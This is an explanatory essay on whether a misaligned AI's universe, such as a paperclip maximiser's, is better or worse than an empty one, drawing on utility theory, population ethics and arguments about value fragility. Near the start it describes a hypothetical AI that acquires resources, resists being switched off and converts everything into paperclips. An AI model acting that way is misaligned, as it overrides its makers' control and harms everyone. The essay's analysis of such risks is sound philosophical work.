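# How bad is a misaligned AI outcome compared with an empty universe?

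## What is being compared, and what would a number mean?

A misaligned optimiser is a powerful AI that controls most of the resources within reach and uses them for goals its makers would not endorse. How good or bad its universe would be is a question for value theory, the part of philosophy concerned with what makes one outcome better than another. One way to pose it is to ask whether the AI's universe would be better than, equal to or worse than a universe with nobody in it, and by how much. Whether anyone will build such an AI, and how to avoid building it, are separate, practical questions.

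The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, or paperclipper for short. Arun's *Let's make paperclips!* gives the standard account. Somebody builds a very capable AI whose only objective is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even without hating anyone, the AI might acquire resources, resist being switched off, and eventually turn everything it can reach, including what humans need to live, into infrastructure for making paperclips. Paperclips stand for any goal that seems arbitrary to humans.

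### The 2013 thought experiment

*Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* (2013), a post by DataPacRat on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, presents the comparison as a forced choice. In option A, all life and sapience in the solar system (and presumably the universe) dies, except for one sapient paperclipping AI. In option B, the AI dies too. Everyone now alive dies in both options, so the choice depends only on the value of the paperclipper and what it does afterwards.

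Partway through the discussion, DataPacRat noted that forum members had called a paperclipper better than, worse than and about as good as a universe without sapience. One person preferred the paperclipper because paperclips are a human invention, so a universe full of them would be a kind of memorial. Another expected the AI to solve hard problems in physics and logistics along the way, and counted those solutions as worthwhile achievements. Others preferred the universe without sapience because the AI might wipe out intelligent life elsewhere, or because they thought a life spent obsessing about paperclips was not worth living. Someone else saw no difference in value because the machine would have no feelings.

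Some of this spread came from people picturing different machines. The post stipulated an AI that can think abstractly but left open whether it feels anything. One commenter had been imagining paperclippers as conscious, then recalled that the original example was probably a nonsentient machine and admitted they had muddled their intuitions.

Another commenter objected that once everybody is dead, nobody is left for either outcome to be good or bad for. DataPacRat replied that the judge is the person choosing now, who can prefer one future to another without living to see either. The later literature also takes this approach, which does not require objective moral facts. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-run future, MacAskill (2025) suggests that a sceptic about such facts can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection.

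When one participant declared paperclippers worse than nothing, another asked whether it would be possible to estimate how *much* worse, but the thread never produced a figure. DataPacRat had planned a rough measurement for anyone who preferred the paperclipper to nothing. They would next compare it with a single bacterium, then with a self-sustaining population of trilobites, then with australopithecines, until the two sides seemed equal. One person put that point between the trilobites and the australopithecines, nearer the australopithecines. This method can place the paperclipper between two neighbouring options, but it doesn't measure how far apart those options are. It also has no options worse than nothing, so it can't show how much worse than nothing a paperclipper would be.

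### Three baselines

The word "nothing" is also ambiguous, since Option B could mean either a permanently empty universe or human extinction. The comparison depends on which is meant. In a permanently empty universe, no being with experiences or interests exists now or at any later time. Human extinction is a weaker condition, in which humanity ends and leaves no morally valuable successor, but aliens may be alive somewhere and new life may evolve.

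One commenter's choice depended on whether life could arise again. They first chose B, the empty universe, because a paperclipper would probably stop life from re-emerging. If life were certain never to arise again naturally, they would switch to A, the paperclipper, on the small chance that accumulated errors in the machine might produce something worthwhile. If the AI could not produce life by accident either, they would return to B, because the universe contains cool things that would be less cool as paperclips. Another participant said it would be cleaner to compare the paperclipper with a sterile universe. DataPacRat replied that they had wanted to ask that question, but had "waffled a bit" because they were not confident how sterile our own universe is over the long term.

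So one person can consistently rank a paperclipper above an empty universe and below human extinction. Suppose Anna values an empty universe at 0 and the best realistic future at 1. She thinks that if humans died out, there would be a one in ten chance that another species would build a future a tenth as good as the best one, so she values human extinction at 0.01. A paperclipper would prevent any such species from getting started, but she values the machine itself at 0.001. For her, a paperclipper is therefore 0.001 better than an empty universe and 0.009 worse than human extinction. Whether she should call it "better than nothing" depends on whether "nothing" means an empty universe or human extinction.

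Most discussion of AI catastrophe implicitly compares it with a future that humans control, rather than with an empty universe. By that comparison, a takeover can be a disaster even if the optimiser's universe is worth the same as an empty one, because people lose the future they would otherwise have had. The deaths of everyone now alive, which cancelled out of the 2013 question, also count in full. The size of the loss depends on how good the human future would have been. MacAskill's working guess is that, if humanity gets through this century, its expected future is less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. On that guess, a takeover worth 0 would lose less than a tenth of the value of the best feasible future. A takeover worth −0.25 could mean a loss of up to 0.35, most of it from what the AI brings about rather than from the forgone human future. A human-controlled future could also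 turn out worse than nothing, in which case a paperclipper worth 0 would be better.

Someone who says "misaligned AI would be terrible" could mean terrible compared with the future we might have had, or compared with an empty universe. The two claims need different evidence, and a person can accept the first and reject the second.

### From a ranking to a number

A commenter in the 2013 thread chose A, but added that the gap between the options was so small that mixing in even a small probability of some other outcome could easily reverse the choice. The probability needed to reverse a preference is therefore a measure of its strength.

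The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made this exact in 1944. They considered prospects, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, and laid down conditions (axioms) for ranking them. In plain words, they are these:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better, or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if trilobites are better than a paperclipper, and a paperclipper is better than emptiness, then trilobites are better than emptiness.
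- Continuity: if the best future is better than emptiness and emptiness is better than a paperclipper, then some gamble between the best future and the paperclipper is exactly as good as emptiness. No outcome is so bad that it spoils a gamble at any odds, however long.
- Independence: if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of the same third outcome into both does not reverse their order.

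Anyone whose judgements meet all four conditions ranks prospects as if she gave every outcome a number and always preferred the prospect with the higher expected value, which is the sum of its outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. Her value function, *v*, is the rule that assigns these numbers. She does not have to think in numbers, since they only represent how she ranks prospects.

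Some people reject these conditions, which can leave some outcomes without a number. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether even a tiny amount of flourishing life might be better than any quantity of unobserved beauty, a view that violates continuity.

The axioms also leave the choice of zero and unit open. If *v* fits a person's rankings, then so does *a* × *v* + *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*, because multiplying every value by the same positive number and then adding the same amount to each never changes which gamble ranks higher. Mathematicians say the function is "unique up to positive affine transformation". Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but both record the same facts about which things are hotter and by how much. Stating the value of a misaligned optimiser's universe as a number therefore requires choosing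 a zero and a unit.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse as part of his series, sets its scale by fixing two points. Guaranteed extinction has a value of 0, and a guaranteed "best feasible future" has a value of 1. The essay defines the best feasible future as one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how things could go, according to a well-informed probability distribution. This makes it a realistic ceiling, well short of the best future anyone could imagine.

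The zero on this scale is the extinction baseline. Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as the human population going to zero without a morally valuable successor, which doesn't require the rest of the universe to be empty. They later suggest that if the universe is as large as leading cosmological theories imply, a vast number of alien civilisations very likely exist. On their scale, Anna's paperclipper scores (0.001 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or about −0.009, although she thinks it slightly better than an empty universe. Extinction also has to be defined more narrowly before it can be worth exactly zero, because a violent end next year and a gentle one after a million happy years differ in value. The zero could be, for example, everybody painlessly ceasing to exist in the near future.

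With both points fixed, any future *F* between them can be valued by comparing it with a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. The value *v*(*F*) is the *p* at which the gamble is exactly as good as getting *F* for certain. For example, if *F* is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, then *v*(*F*) = 0.3.

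Health economists have used this test, called the "standard gamble", with members of the public for decades. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, which concerns people with a type of brain tumour, compares the certainty of living in a given state of health with a gamble that gives perfect health with chance *p* and immediate death otherwise. The value of the health state is again *p*. The cosmic version replaces perfect health with the best feasible future and death with extinction.

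### Outcomes worse than nothing

For an outcome *M* that is worse than nothing, the gamble needs rearranging, since no mixture of the best future and nothing could be as bad as *M*. Nothing becomes the certain option and *M* moves into the gamble. ("Nothing" here means whichever baseline has the value zero, which on the Forethought scale is extinction.) The task is to find the chance *p* at which "the best future with chance *p*, otherwise *M*" is exactly as good as nothing. The gamble's expected value must then be zero:

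*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × *v*(*M*) = 0

and therefore

*v*(*M*) = −*p* / (1 − *p*).

Suppose somebody finds the gamble exactly as good as nothing when *p* is 0.2. She thinks a 20% chance of the best feasible future makes up for an 80% chance of *M*, so she can't think *M* is very bad, and the formula gives it a value of −0.2 / 0.8 = −0.25. If she is instead indifferent when *p* is 0.5, she thinks *M* is exactly as bad as the best future is good, and its value is −1. If she is indifferent only when *p* reaches 0.99, she thinks *M* is 99 times as bad as the best future is good, and its value is −99.

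The test works just as well when *M* is uncertain, as it would be in practice, because people picture a paperclipper so differently. Suppose a takeover has a 90% chance of leading to a universe of unfeeling machinery worth 0 and a 10% chance of leading to something worth −5. The takeover as a whole is then worth −0.5. A single figure for "misaligned AI" is always an average of this kind, and a small chance of a very bad version can account for nearly all of it.

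Medical researchers have also used this rearranged gamble, because some people consider some states of health worse than death. Patrick, Starks and colleagues (1994), in *Measuring Preferences for Health States Worse than Death*, adapted existing methods to measure such judgements among well adults and nursing home residents. A later British survey, which Kharroubi (2018) re-analyses in *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D health state preference based data*, used the gamble itself. Interviewers asked people about the worst state a health questionnaire could describe, known as "the pits". Anyone who thought it worse than death chose between certain death and a gamble that would lead to either full health or the pits, and the interviewer varied the odds until the person was indifferent.

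From these answers, the survey team recorded the value as −*p*, but the axioms require −*p* / (1 − *p*).

| Chance *p* of the best outcome at the balance point | Chance of *M* | Value from the axioms, −*p* / (1 − *p*) | Value under the survey's rule, −*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −99 | −0.99 |

The survey's rule stops any value from falling below −1, but the resulting values no longer match respondents' choices. A respondent might say that a gamble with a 99% chance of full health and a 1% chance of the bad state is exactly as good as death, which is valued at zero. The rule gives the bad state a value of −0.99, which makes the gamble's expected value about 0.98, almost as good as full health.

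Health economists have a practical reason for doing this. *The QALY is ableist* explains that negative values have no lower limit, so a few very low answers can greatly lower an average, and researchers usually cut the scale off at −1, "rather arbitrarily". A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life weighted by the value of the health in it. Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020) report in *Drop Dead* that the field still has no agreed lower bound, despite much research on the problem.

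The cut-off at −1 can't be used to compare universes, because people disagree about whether the worst outcomes fall below −1. To illustrate how moral views can differ, Forethought gives the worst feasible future a value of −1 on one view and −10,000 on another. Under the formula, the break-even *p* is 0.5 on the first view and about 0.9999 on the second.

The formula also shows that large negative values are very sensitive to small errors in the balance point. When *p* is small, *v*(*M*) is close to −*p*, so an error of one percentage point changes the value by about 0.01. But moving the balance point from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the value from −99 to −999. A claimed value of −99 therefore depends on a much finer judgement about probabilities than a claimed value of −0.25, though the two may look equally precise. Probably nobody can tell by introspection whether their balance point is 0.99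 or 0.999, especially when the prizes are whole universes. Even in the health version, 130 of the 836 people who took part in the British survey did not manage to put a value on the pits, and Kharroubi had to leave them out.

### Sign, size and the true zero

To find the sign of *v*(*M*), we only need to rank *M* against an empty universe. The sign is negative if the empty universe is better. To find the size, we also need to compare gambles. Two people can agree that a paperclipper is worse than an empty universe and differ by a factor of a thousand over how much worse. But if two people both give numbers very close to zero, they would accept nearly all the same gambles even if they disagreed about the sign.

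MacAskill groups human extinction and misaligned AI takeover together as "roughly zero-value" futures, which could mean slightly good or slightly bad. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because the unit is the value of the best feasible future, which is enormous. On moral views in which value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of that value, by Forethought's count of the galaxies within reach. A universe controlled by a misaligned AI could be as bad as that society is good and still round to zero. "Roughly zero" rules out much more on a view that puts a low ceiling on value, where a flourishing society confined to our solar system already scores 0.8 in the essay's illustration.

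Some claims about these numbers also depend on where the zero sits, as Sampson and colleagues explain for health. Money has a true zero, which is having none, so €2 is twice as much as €1. If QALYs were on a scale with equal steps but an arbitrary zero, a gain from 2 to 6 would still be twice as big as a gain from 2 to 4, since both are differences, but it would be wrong to call 6 QALYs three times as much as 2. Sampson and colleagues argue that setting the zero of health at "dead" was an arbitrary choice made early in the method's history, and that measurement theory doesn't require it.

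How many times worse one universe is than another also depends on where we set zero. Suppose extinction is zero, outcome *M* is worth −1, and a worse outcome *N* is worth −2, so *N* is twice as bad as *M*. Now set zero at a permanently empty universe instead, and suppose this is half a unit worse than extinction, as it might be for someone with high hopes for other life. *M* is then worth −0.5 and *N* is worth −1.5, so *N* is three times as bad as *M*, although nobody's views have changed. An outcome that was worth −0.2 would now be worth +0.3 and would no longer count as bad.

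Moving the zero doesn't change claims about differences. The step from *M* down to *N* is still exactly as large as the step from extinction up to the best feasible future. "*M* is worse than extinction" and "*N* is twice as far below extinction as *M* is" also still hold, because both are measured from extinction. Every choice between gambles stays the same. But calling an outcome bad, or twice as bad as another, without a reference point is meaningful only if there is a true zero, an outcome that is neither good nor bad in itself. An empty universe is the obvious candidate, but no pattern of choices between gambles could show that it is neutral, since the axioms fit any zero equally well.

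## Does an empty universe have a value of zero?

Assigning the empty universe a value of 0 can be just a choice of scale, like measuring heights from the kitchen floor. But people who do this often also believe that an empty universe is neutral, with nothing good or bad about it, and that they know which inhabited universes are better or worse than it. Those beliefs are claims about value, and choices between gambles can't establish them. They have to come from population ethics, the part of value theory that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

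A small example shows how much the main theories disagree. Twelve people live in a world that contains nothing else of value. Ten have lives at +5 and two at −20, where each number measures how good the whole life is for the person living it. Is this better than a world in which nobody ever lives?

| View | How to value a world | The twelve lives | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Add up everyone's welfare | 10 | 0 |
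| Average | Divide that sum by the number of people | 0.83 | Undefined |
| Critical-level, with a level of 2 | Take 2 from each life, then add up | −14 | 0 |
| Asymmetry, simplest version | Add up the miserable lives only | −40 | 0 |
| Minimalist | Add up only the bad things, inside every life | −40 or lower | 0 |

The figures +5 and −20 already rely on a zero, the value of a neutral life. *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga) defines this as a life that is neither better nor worse, for the person leading it, than a life without any experiences. Where we set this zero doesn't affect how the totals rank worlds with the same number of people. If we decide we have been too generous and take one point off everybody, every world of twelve people loses twelve points and their order stays the same. But the empty world stays at zero, while the total for our twelve people falls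 from 10 to −2, putting them below it. So a small change in our view of what makes a life worth living can change whether we rank a world above or below an empty one.

### Adding lives up

On the total view, an empty world is worth zero because there is no welfare to add up. In *Population axiology*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves writes the value of a world as the number of people multiplied by their average welfare, which equals the sum of everyone's welfare. In the example, the ten good lives contribute 50 and the two bad ones −40, so the world is better than an empty one by 10.

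The usual objection to the total view is that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, however good a world of excellent lives may be, some much larger world is better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. The view also implies that a universe containing just one person with a barely good life is better than an empty one.

Critical-level views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by subtracting a fixed amount from each life's welfare before adding up the total. This amount, the critical level, is the welfare at which an extra life makes the world neither better nor worse. With a critical level of 2, each of the ten good lives contributes 3 and each of the two bad ones −22, so the world is worth 30 − 44 = −14. The empty world is still worth 0, because it has no lives to subtract from, so it is better than the world with twelve lives.

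With a critical level of 2, a world can be worse than an empty one even if nobody in it is miserable. Ten people at +1 give a total of −10, and a million give −1,000,000, although all of them have lives worth living. Greaves also describes a consequence called the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding thirty people at +1 lowers the total by 30, while adding one person at −20 lowers it by only 22, so on this view it is better to add the miserable person. A lower critical level makes this problem less severe, but then a huge population of lives just above that level can be better than a small population of wonderful ones.

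The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, applies critical-level views to animals. If the critical level is high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, most wild animals probably fall below it, even if their lives are worth living. An empty planet would then be better than one full of mildly contented animals. Mogensen makes a similar point about the economist Robin Hanson's imagined economy of emulated human minds, in which copies that exist for only minutes or hours do most of the work. Such short lives would probably also fall below the critical level, so a future that looks very good on the total view could be catastrophic on a critical-level view.

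### When there is nobody to average

The twelve lives have an average welfare of 10/12, or about 0.83. The empty world has no average, because calculating one would mean dividing zero by zero. For this reason, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) leave worlds without welfare subjects out of their formal treatment in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*.

The average view gives us no reason to value the empty world at zero. If everyone's welfare is +5 and people disappear one by one, the average doesn't approach zero but stays at +5 until the last person is gone, just as it would stay at −20 if everyone's welfare were −20. We could still stipulate that the empty world is worth zero. The average view would then agree with the total view about which worlds are better than nothing, since a population's average always has the same sign as its total.

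The real comparison is easier because people have already lived, even if the universe is empty from now on. Population ethics ranks whole histories, so the average has to include past lives. Suppose there have been 1,000 past lives with an average welfare of +2. Adding our twelve people lowers the average to about 1.986, so it would be better to leave the universe empty from now on. If the past average was −1 instead, adding them raises it to about −0.978, so it would be better to add them.

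Tarsney and Thomas prove a general version of this result. When the population unaffected by a choice is large enough, the average view ranks the options as a critical-level view would, with the critical level set at that population's average welfare. Wild animals make up most of the lives that have ever existed on Earth, and Mogensen notes that there is some reason to fear their average welfare is negative. If so, the critical level would be negative too, and adding people whose lives are not worth living could improve the world, provided they suffered a little less than the average.

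Most population ethicists find it very hard to believe that adding miserable lives can be good if it raises average welfare. Derek Parfit gave the example of a population in hell that could raise its average by having children who would suffer slightly less than their parents. The general public may be less sure. When Mogensen and colleagues showed non-philosophers concrete examples of populations, people tended to approve of adding miserable lives if this raised the average. When asked about it in the abstract, they tended to disapprove, but only mildly, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), where 4 is the midpoint.

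### Happy people and miserable people

Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, describes a common intuition that creating people is morally neutral in itself if it brings no benefit to those already living. But most people think it bad to create someone whose life will be full of uncompensated suffering. Together, these judgements form the procreation asymmetry, on which extra miserable lives make the world worse but extra happy lives make it neither better nor worse.

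The simplest way to apply the asymmetry is to ignore the ten people at +5 and count only the two at −20. The twelve lives are then worth −40, and no population could be better than having no people at all. Several philosophers have similarly argued that the asymmetry favours extinction, since any large future population will include somebody miserable.

However, this conclusion depends on what "neutral" means. Greaves recounts Broome's argument that it can't mean "equally good". Suppose we could add Ben to a world, with his wellbeing at either 5 or 100. If adding a happy person left the world exactly as good as before, both worlds with Ben would be equal to the world without him, and therefore to each other. But Ben's life is clearly better at 100 than at 5. "Neutral" must therefore mean that the new world is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the original.

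That undermines the simple sum. In Mogensen's example, the first world contains only Afryea, with a welfare level of 5. The second world adds Beom-seok and Csaba, each at 1. Neutrality implies that the first world is not better than the second. In the third world, Afryea is at 5, Beom-seok is at −1 and Csaba is at 5. The third world is plausibly better than the second, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. If the first world were better than the third, it would also be better than the second, which neutrality rules out. So adding one bad life and one good life to Afryea's world does not make it worse.

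The same reasoning can be tried on the twelve lives by supposing that all twelve people are at +0.1. By neutrality, an empty world is not better than that one. Moving from that world to the original example gives ten people 4.9 more each, or 49 in total, and takes 20.1 from each of the other two, or 40.2 in total. Anyone who thinks this change is an improvement must accept that the empty world isn't better than the original example either. The change is harder to accept as an improvement than the one in Mogensen's case, because two people go from just above neutral to misery. Someone who denies that it is an improvement can keep the asymmetry and still prefer the empty world.

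Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because a bad change combined with a neutral one can be neutral overall. Mogensen points out that the same can happen to a good change. If Afryea's welfare rises from 5 to 6 and Beom-seok comes into existence at 1, the result need not be better than Afryea alone at 5, even though she has gained and he has a life worth living. People who accept the asymmetry can therefore avoid saying that the empty universe is best, but they also find it hard to say that a flourishing universe is better. Many inhabited universes would be neither better nor worse than the empty one, nor equally good, so the empty universe could not serve as the zero of a single scale.

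### Minimalist views

Minimalist views also deny that happiness within a life has positive value of its own. On these views, bad things such as suffering have negative value, nothing has positive value of its own, and an outcome is better the less bad it contains. Pleasure matters only if it prevents or relieves something bad. The ten figures of +5 are therefore misleading, because each combines good and bad. If each of those lives contains 15 points of pleasure and 10 of suffering, a minimalist counts only the suffering. The ten lives then contribute −100 instead of +50, and the whole world is worth −140 or less.

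On minimalist views, nothing has positive value, so no universe can be better than an empty one, which contains nothing bad. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who defends such a view, concludes that the best possible population size is zero and denies that positive welfare exists. An inhabited universe can be as good as an empty one only if every life in it is completely untroubled, an ideal shared by many people who don't hold minimalist views. On a related view, happiness matters only when comparing outcomes with equal amounts of suffering. A universe of perfectly happy people would then be better than an empty one, but a single headache would make it worse.

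The standard objection is that such views favour ending the world. In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a weapon that could painlessly kill every human at once. He argued that a view that aims only to minimise suffering must favour using it, since everyone would otherwise suffer at least a little. Mogensen points out that the argument needs revising, because animals would go on suffering after humans were gone. But a minimalist who judges only by outcomes and experiences has to accept a revised version in which all life ends. On this view, even in a world of countless blissful lives where one person will feel one moment of mild distress, the best outcome is for everything to stop painlessly before that moment.

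Minimalists reply that people judge this case unfairly because they favour whatever already exists and blame actions more than omissions. A fairer question is whether to create the near-paradise out of nothing, knowing that somebody in it will suffer. The possible outcomes from then on are the same, so anyone who judges by outcomes alone should give the same answer to both questions. Minimalists also argue that our horror of ending a world comes from real killing, which causes terror and grief and takes people away from those who need them. The thought experiment excludes all of that, but we may feel the same horror anyway. These are good reasons to distrust our first reaction, but many people would presumably still create the near-paradise, and minimalists would have to convince them that its bliss adds no value.

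Minimalists also point out that rival views sometimes imply that ending the world would be better. On the total view, this is true whenever future misery exceeds future happiness, even if only by a pinprick. The total view can also imply that we should replace an eternally peaceful and contented world with one that has enough intense bliss before it ends in hell. Minimalists think this replacement would be much worse than a painless end. But on the total view, ending the world is better only if its future is bad overall, whereas on a minimalist view one flaw is enough. A minimalist would answer that "bad overall" assumes happiness can make up for suffering, which is the point in dispute. So examples about ending the world won't settle the matter unless we already have a view about whether happiness is good in itself.

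Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives* explains that a life can still have positive value on these views by helping others, which we miss if we consider each life in isolation. But an empty universe has nobody who needs help, so this gives minimalists no reason to think that filling it would improve it. Accepting this ranking doesn't mean favouring violence, which Knutsson explicitly rules out.

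### Benatar's asymmetry

The philosopher David Benatar also thinks it would be better if there were no conscious life, but he accepts that pleasure is good for people who exist. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that the absence of pain is good even when nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it.

In Mogensen's version of the argument, Csaba lives through two periods, one of pure bliss worth 5 and one of mild suffering worth −1. If Csaba had never existed, the absence of that suffering would have been good, while the absence of the bliss would not have been bad. Compared with never existing, existing therefore has a disadvantage and no advantage. Benatar concludes that never existing would have been better for Csaba and, since every life includes some suffering, for everyone else. That includes all twelve people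 in the earlier example, even the ten at +5.

Elizabeth Harman, Ben Bradley, David DeGrazia and Jeff McMahan have criticised the argument. Bradley objects that the premises are inconsistent. If Csaba's bliss is good and its absence is neutral, the bliss is better than its absence, so existing has an advantage. Benatar draws an analogy with two patients. One often falls ill but recovers quickly, and the other never falls ill but would recover slowly. Quick recovery is good for the first patient, and the second isn't worse off for lacking it. But quick recovery is useful only for getting rid of illness, while pleasure seems good in itself. Someone who thinks pleasure is like quick recovery should probably be a minimalist.

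Mogensen disputes Benatar's inference, not his premises. Benatar assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall, which greedy neutrality already puts in doubt. Benatar also says that we should be indifferent between never existing and a life with some pleasure and no suffering. Csaba's life, with 5 in the first period and −1 in the second, seems better than a life with 1 point of pleasure in each period and no suffering, since the extra happiness in the first period more than makes up for the suffering in the second. But if Csaba's life is better than a life that is no worse than never existing, it can't be worse than never existing. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to deny that it is ever worth suffering at one time for greater happiness at another.

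Benatar's asymmetry also makes it odd to give an empty universe a value of zero. If the absence of pain is good even when nobody exists, an empty universe seems to have positive value. But we could never add up how good it is, because there is no limit to the pains that could have occurred and didn't. The claim makes more sense as a comparison between an empty universe and a particular inhabited one. In the 2013 LessWrong thread, one person thought the asymmetry favoured destroying the AI along with everything else, but found the argument hard to accept and preferred the paperclipper.

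### Value without minds

All these theories measure a world by the lives in it. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody ever sees. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and stars, and the other is a heap of filth. He thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. If he was right, a universe without minds can be better or worse depending on what it contains, so its value need not be zero.

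We compare the two worlds by picturing them, so our preference may come from the pleasure of looking at one and disgust at the other. Later in the same book, Moore himself called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with that of being conscious of beauty, and by 1912 he doubted that anything without consciousness could be good in itself.

The *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* thread contains the same disagreement. One person was tempted to destroy the paperclipper because it might ruin beautiful rock formations, but wasn't sure they cared about rocks nobody would see. They suspected real value needs both an object and somebody to appreciate it. DataPacRat, who started the thread, thought a timeline with no minds to care about anything wasn't worth caring about. Another person chose the paperclipper because they valued, "at least a tiny bit", anything that brings order out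 of chaos.

Another test in the thread compared two dead planets that look identical from outside. One is solid rock, while the other has copies of every museum and library on Earth buried at its centre, where nobody will ever find them. One person would choose the planet with the libraries if it cost nothing, but wouldn't pay five dollars for it. This suggests that even someone who thinks a mindless world has value may think it has very little.

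### A universe of mindless paperclips

If a paperclipper has no experiences or interests, and neither does anything it builds, its universe is also empty. It is therefore as good as an empty universe of rocks and stars on every theory that counts only lives. Both are worth 0 on the total, critical-level and minimalist views. On the average view, neither has a defined value if nobody ever lived, and both have the same value if the same people lived in the past.

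The sign of an outcome's value can change if zero stands for human extinction instead of an empty universe. Anna, who valued extinction at 0.01 because of what other species might build, would give the mindless paperclips about −0.01. A minimalist would expect those species to suffer, so would give the paperclips a positive value for keeping the universe empty. Someone with a critical-level view would also give them a positive value if they expected most of the new lives to fall below the critical level.

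If lifeless things have value, whether a misaligned AI's universe is better or worse than an empty one also depends on what "empty" means. Suppose someone values the complete absence of matter at 0, a natural universe of mountains and nebulae at 3, and a universe of paperclips at 1. The paperclips are then better than no matter by 1 and worse than the natural universe by 2. Someone who admires order more than scenery might value the paperclips at 4, making them better than both. But if unseen things matter as little as Moore came to think, all these differences are tiny, and a misaligned AI's universe would have to contain minds to be much better or much worse than an empty one.

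## What could make a misaligned AI's universe better than nothing?

A misaligned AI might have experiences of its own or build other minds that do. Many people who worry about AI takeover still expect such an AI's universe to be worth roughly nothing. They think good things are so specific that an AI aiming at something else would rarely produce them.

### Why the value might be close to zero

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that the future will contain almost nothing worth having unless the goals shaping it carry over human morality in detail.

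To show why, Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might work out the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that cares about feelings, but not about what they refer to, would feel it had helped a friend or made a discovery without doing either. A mind that values everything except subjective experience would make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he wasn't sure such a mind is possible. He thinks losing any one of these values would ruin the future, but allows that losing some others would not.

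Even a very intelligent AI would not see making endless paperclips as a mistake, because by its own standards it isn't one. Yudkowsky thinks humans want novelty for its own sake because of an accident of evolution. Exploring was useful to our ancestors, and natural selection turned a useful habit into something we simply want. An AI would explore only as long as exploring helped it find better ways to make paperclips, then use the best method over and over. Some people would happily leave the future to strange alien minds. Yudkowsky would welcome strange minds too, but he argues that enjoying variety is itself a human value, and that a paperclipper has no reason to provide any.

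MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a related conclusion in *No Easy Eutopia* by asking how much value a given amount of matter and energy can produce. They argue that on views like the total view, where value grows roughly in proportion to resources, value per unit of resources is fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses produce vastly more value than almost all the others. An AI that chooses how to use a galaxy without caring about value will almost certainly miss those few uses, and so achieve almost none of the possible value.

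Value might be distributed like this if it is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose a future gets a random score between 0 and 1 on each of five independent factors, and its value is the five scores multiplied together. The average score on each factor is 0.5, but the average value is only about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, while the best one in a thousand are worth 0.48 or more. Only about 1.5% are worth at least half that, or 0.24. One very low score can make a future nearly worthless even if its other scores are high. With six factors, for example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.02.

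This is a toy model, and its results depend heavily on multiplying the five scores. If we averaged them instead, a future that failed completely on one factor could still be worth 0.8. The model also can't produce a universe worse than nothing, because no factor can fall below zero. "Almost none" is relative to the value of the best feasible future, so it could still be a great deal compared with an empty universe. The argument from resources is weaker on views that put a low ceiling on value, though MacAskill and Moorhouse think most of those views are hard to satisfy in other ways.

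### Doubts about fragility

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to find a more formal argument behind Yudkowsky's examples. The closest he has seen is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Suppose an AI's goal is to maximise laughter. On ordinary evenings, more laughter usually means more fun. But an AI that can rearrange a whole galaxy has far more options, and the arrangement with the most laughter might be a vast array of loudspeakers. At that extreme, laughter is no longer evidence of fun, so we should expect about as much fun as in a random arrangement of matter, which is almost none.

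Carlsmith doesn't think this shows that a goal has to be exactly right. Someone would still need to explain when and why pursuing the goal stops producing good outcomes. He also cites the AI researcher Katja Grace's point that removing boredom or consciousness is a very particular kind of change. Other small changes to our values might do much less harm.

His main worry is that the argument applies to humans too. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or wonderful experiences inside a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky treats as ruined futures. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each fill the universe with something the other finds worthless. One person's values can also shift slightly after reading a book or falling in love. If small differences always destroyed value, each of us would have to regard our own future selves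 and almost everyone else as paperclippers.

Carlsmith thinks many humans would do far better than paperclips. If so, value can survive some differences, perhaps including some of those between humans and AIs. Humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but he points out that nobody has shown these similarities would keep human values from diverging under the same pressure. This argument doesn't apply to the paperclipper, whose goal was never close to ours. It is more relevant to an AI with recognisably human goals that are slightly wrong.

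The argument also assumes that one AI controls everything. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that several competing AIs might produce a more complex and interesting world. Carlsmith doubts that variety alone would make the world much better. He imagines AIs that want staples fighting and trading with AIs that want thumbtacks, and asks how much better that is than a universe with only one such product.

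### The AI's own welfare

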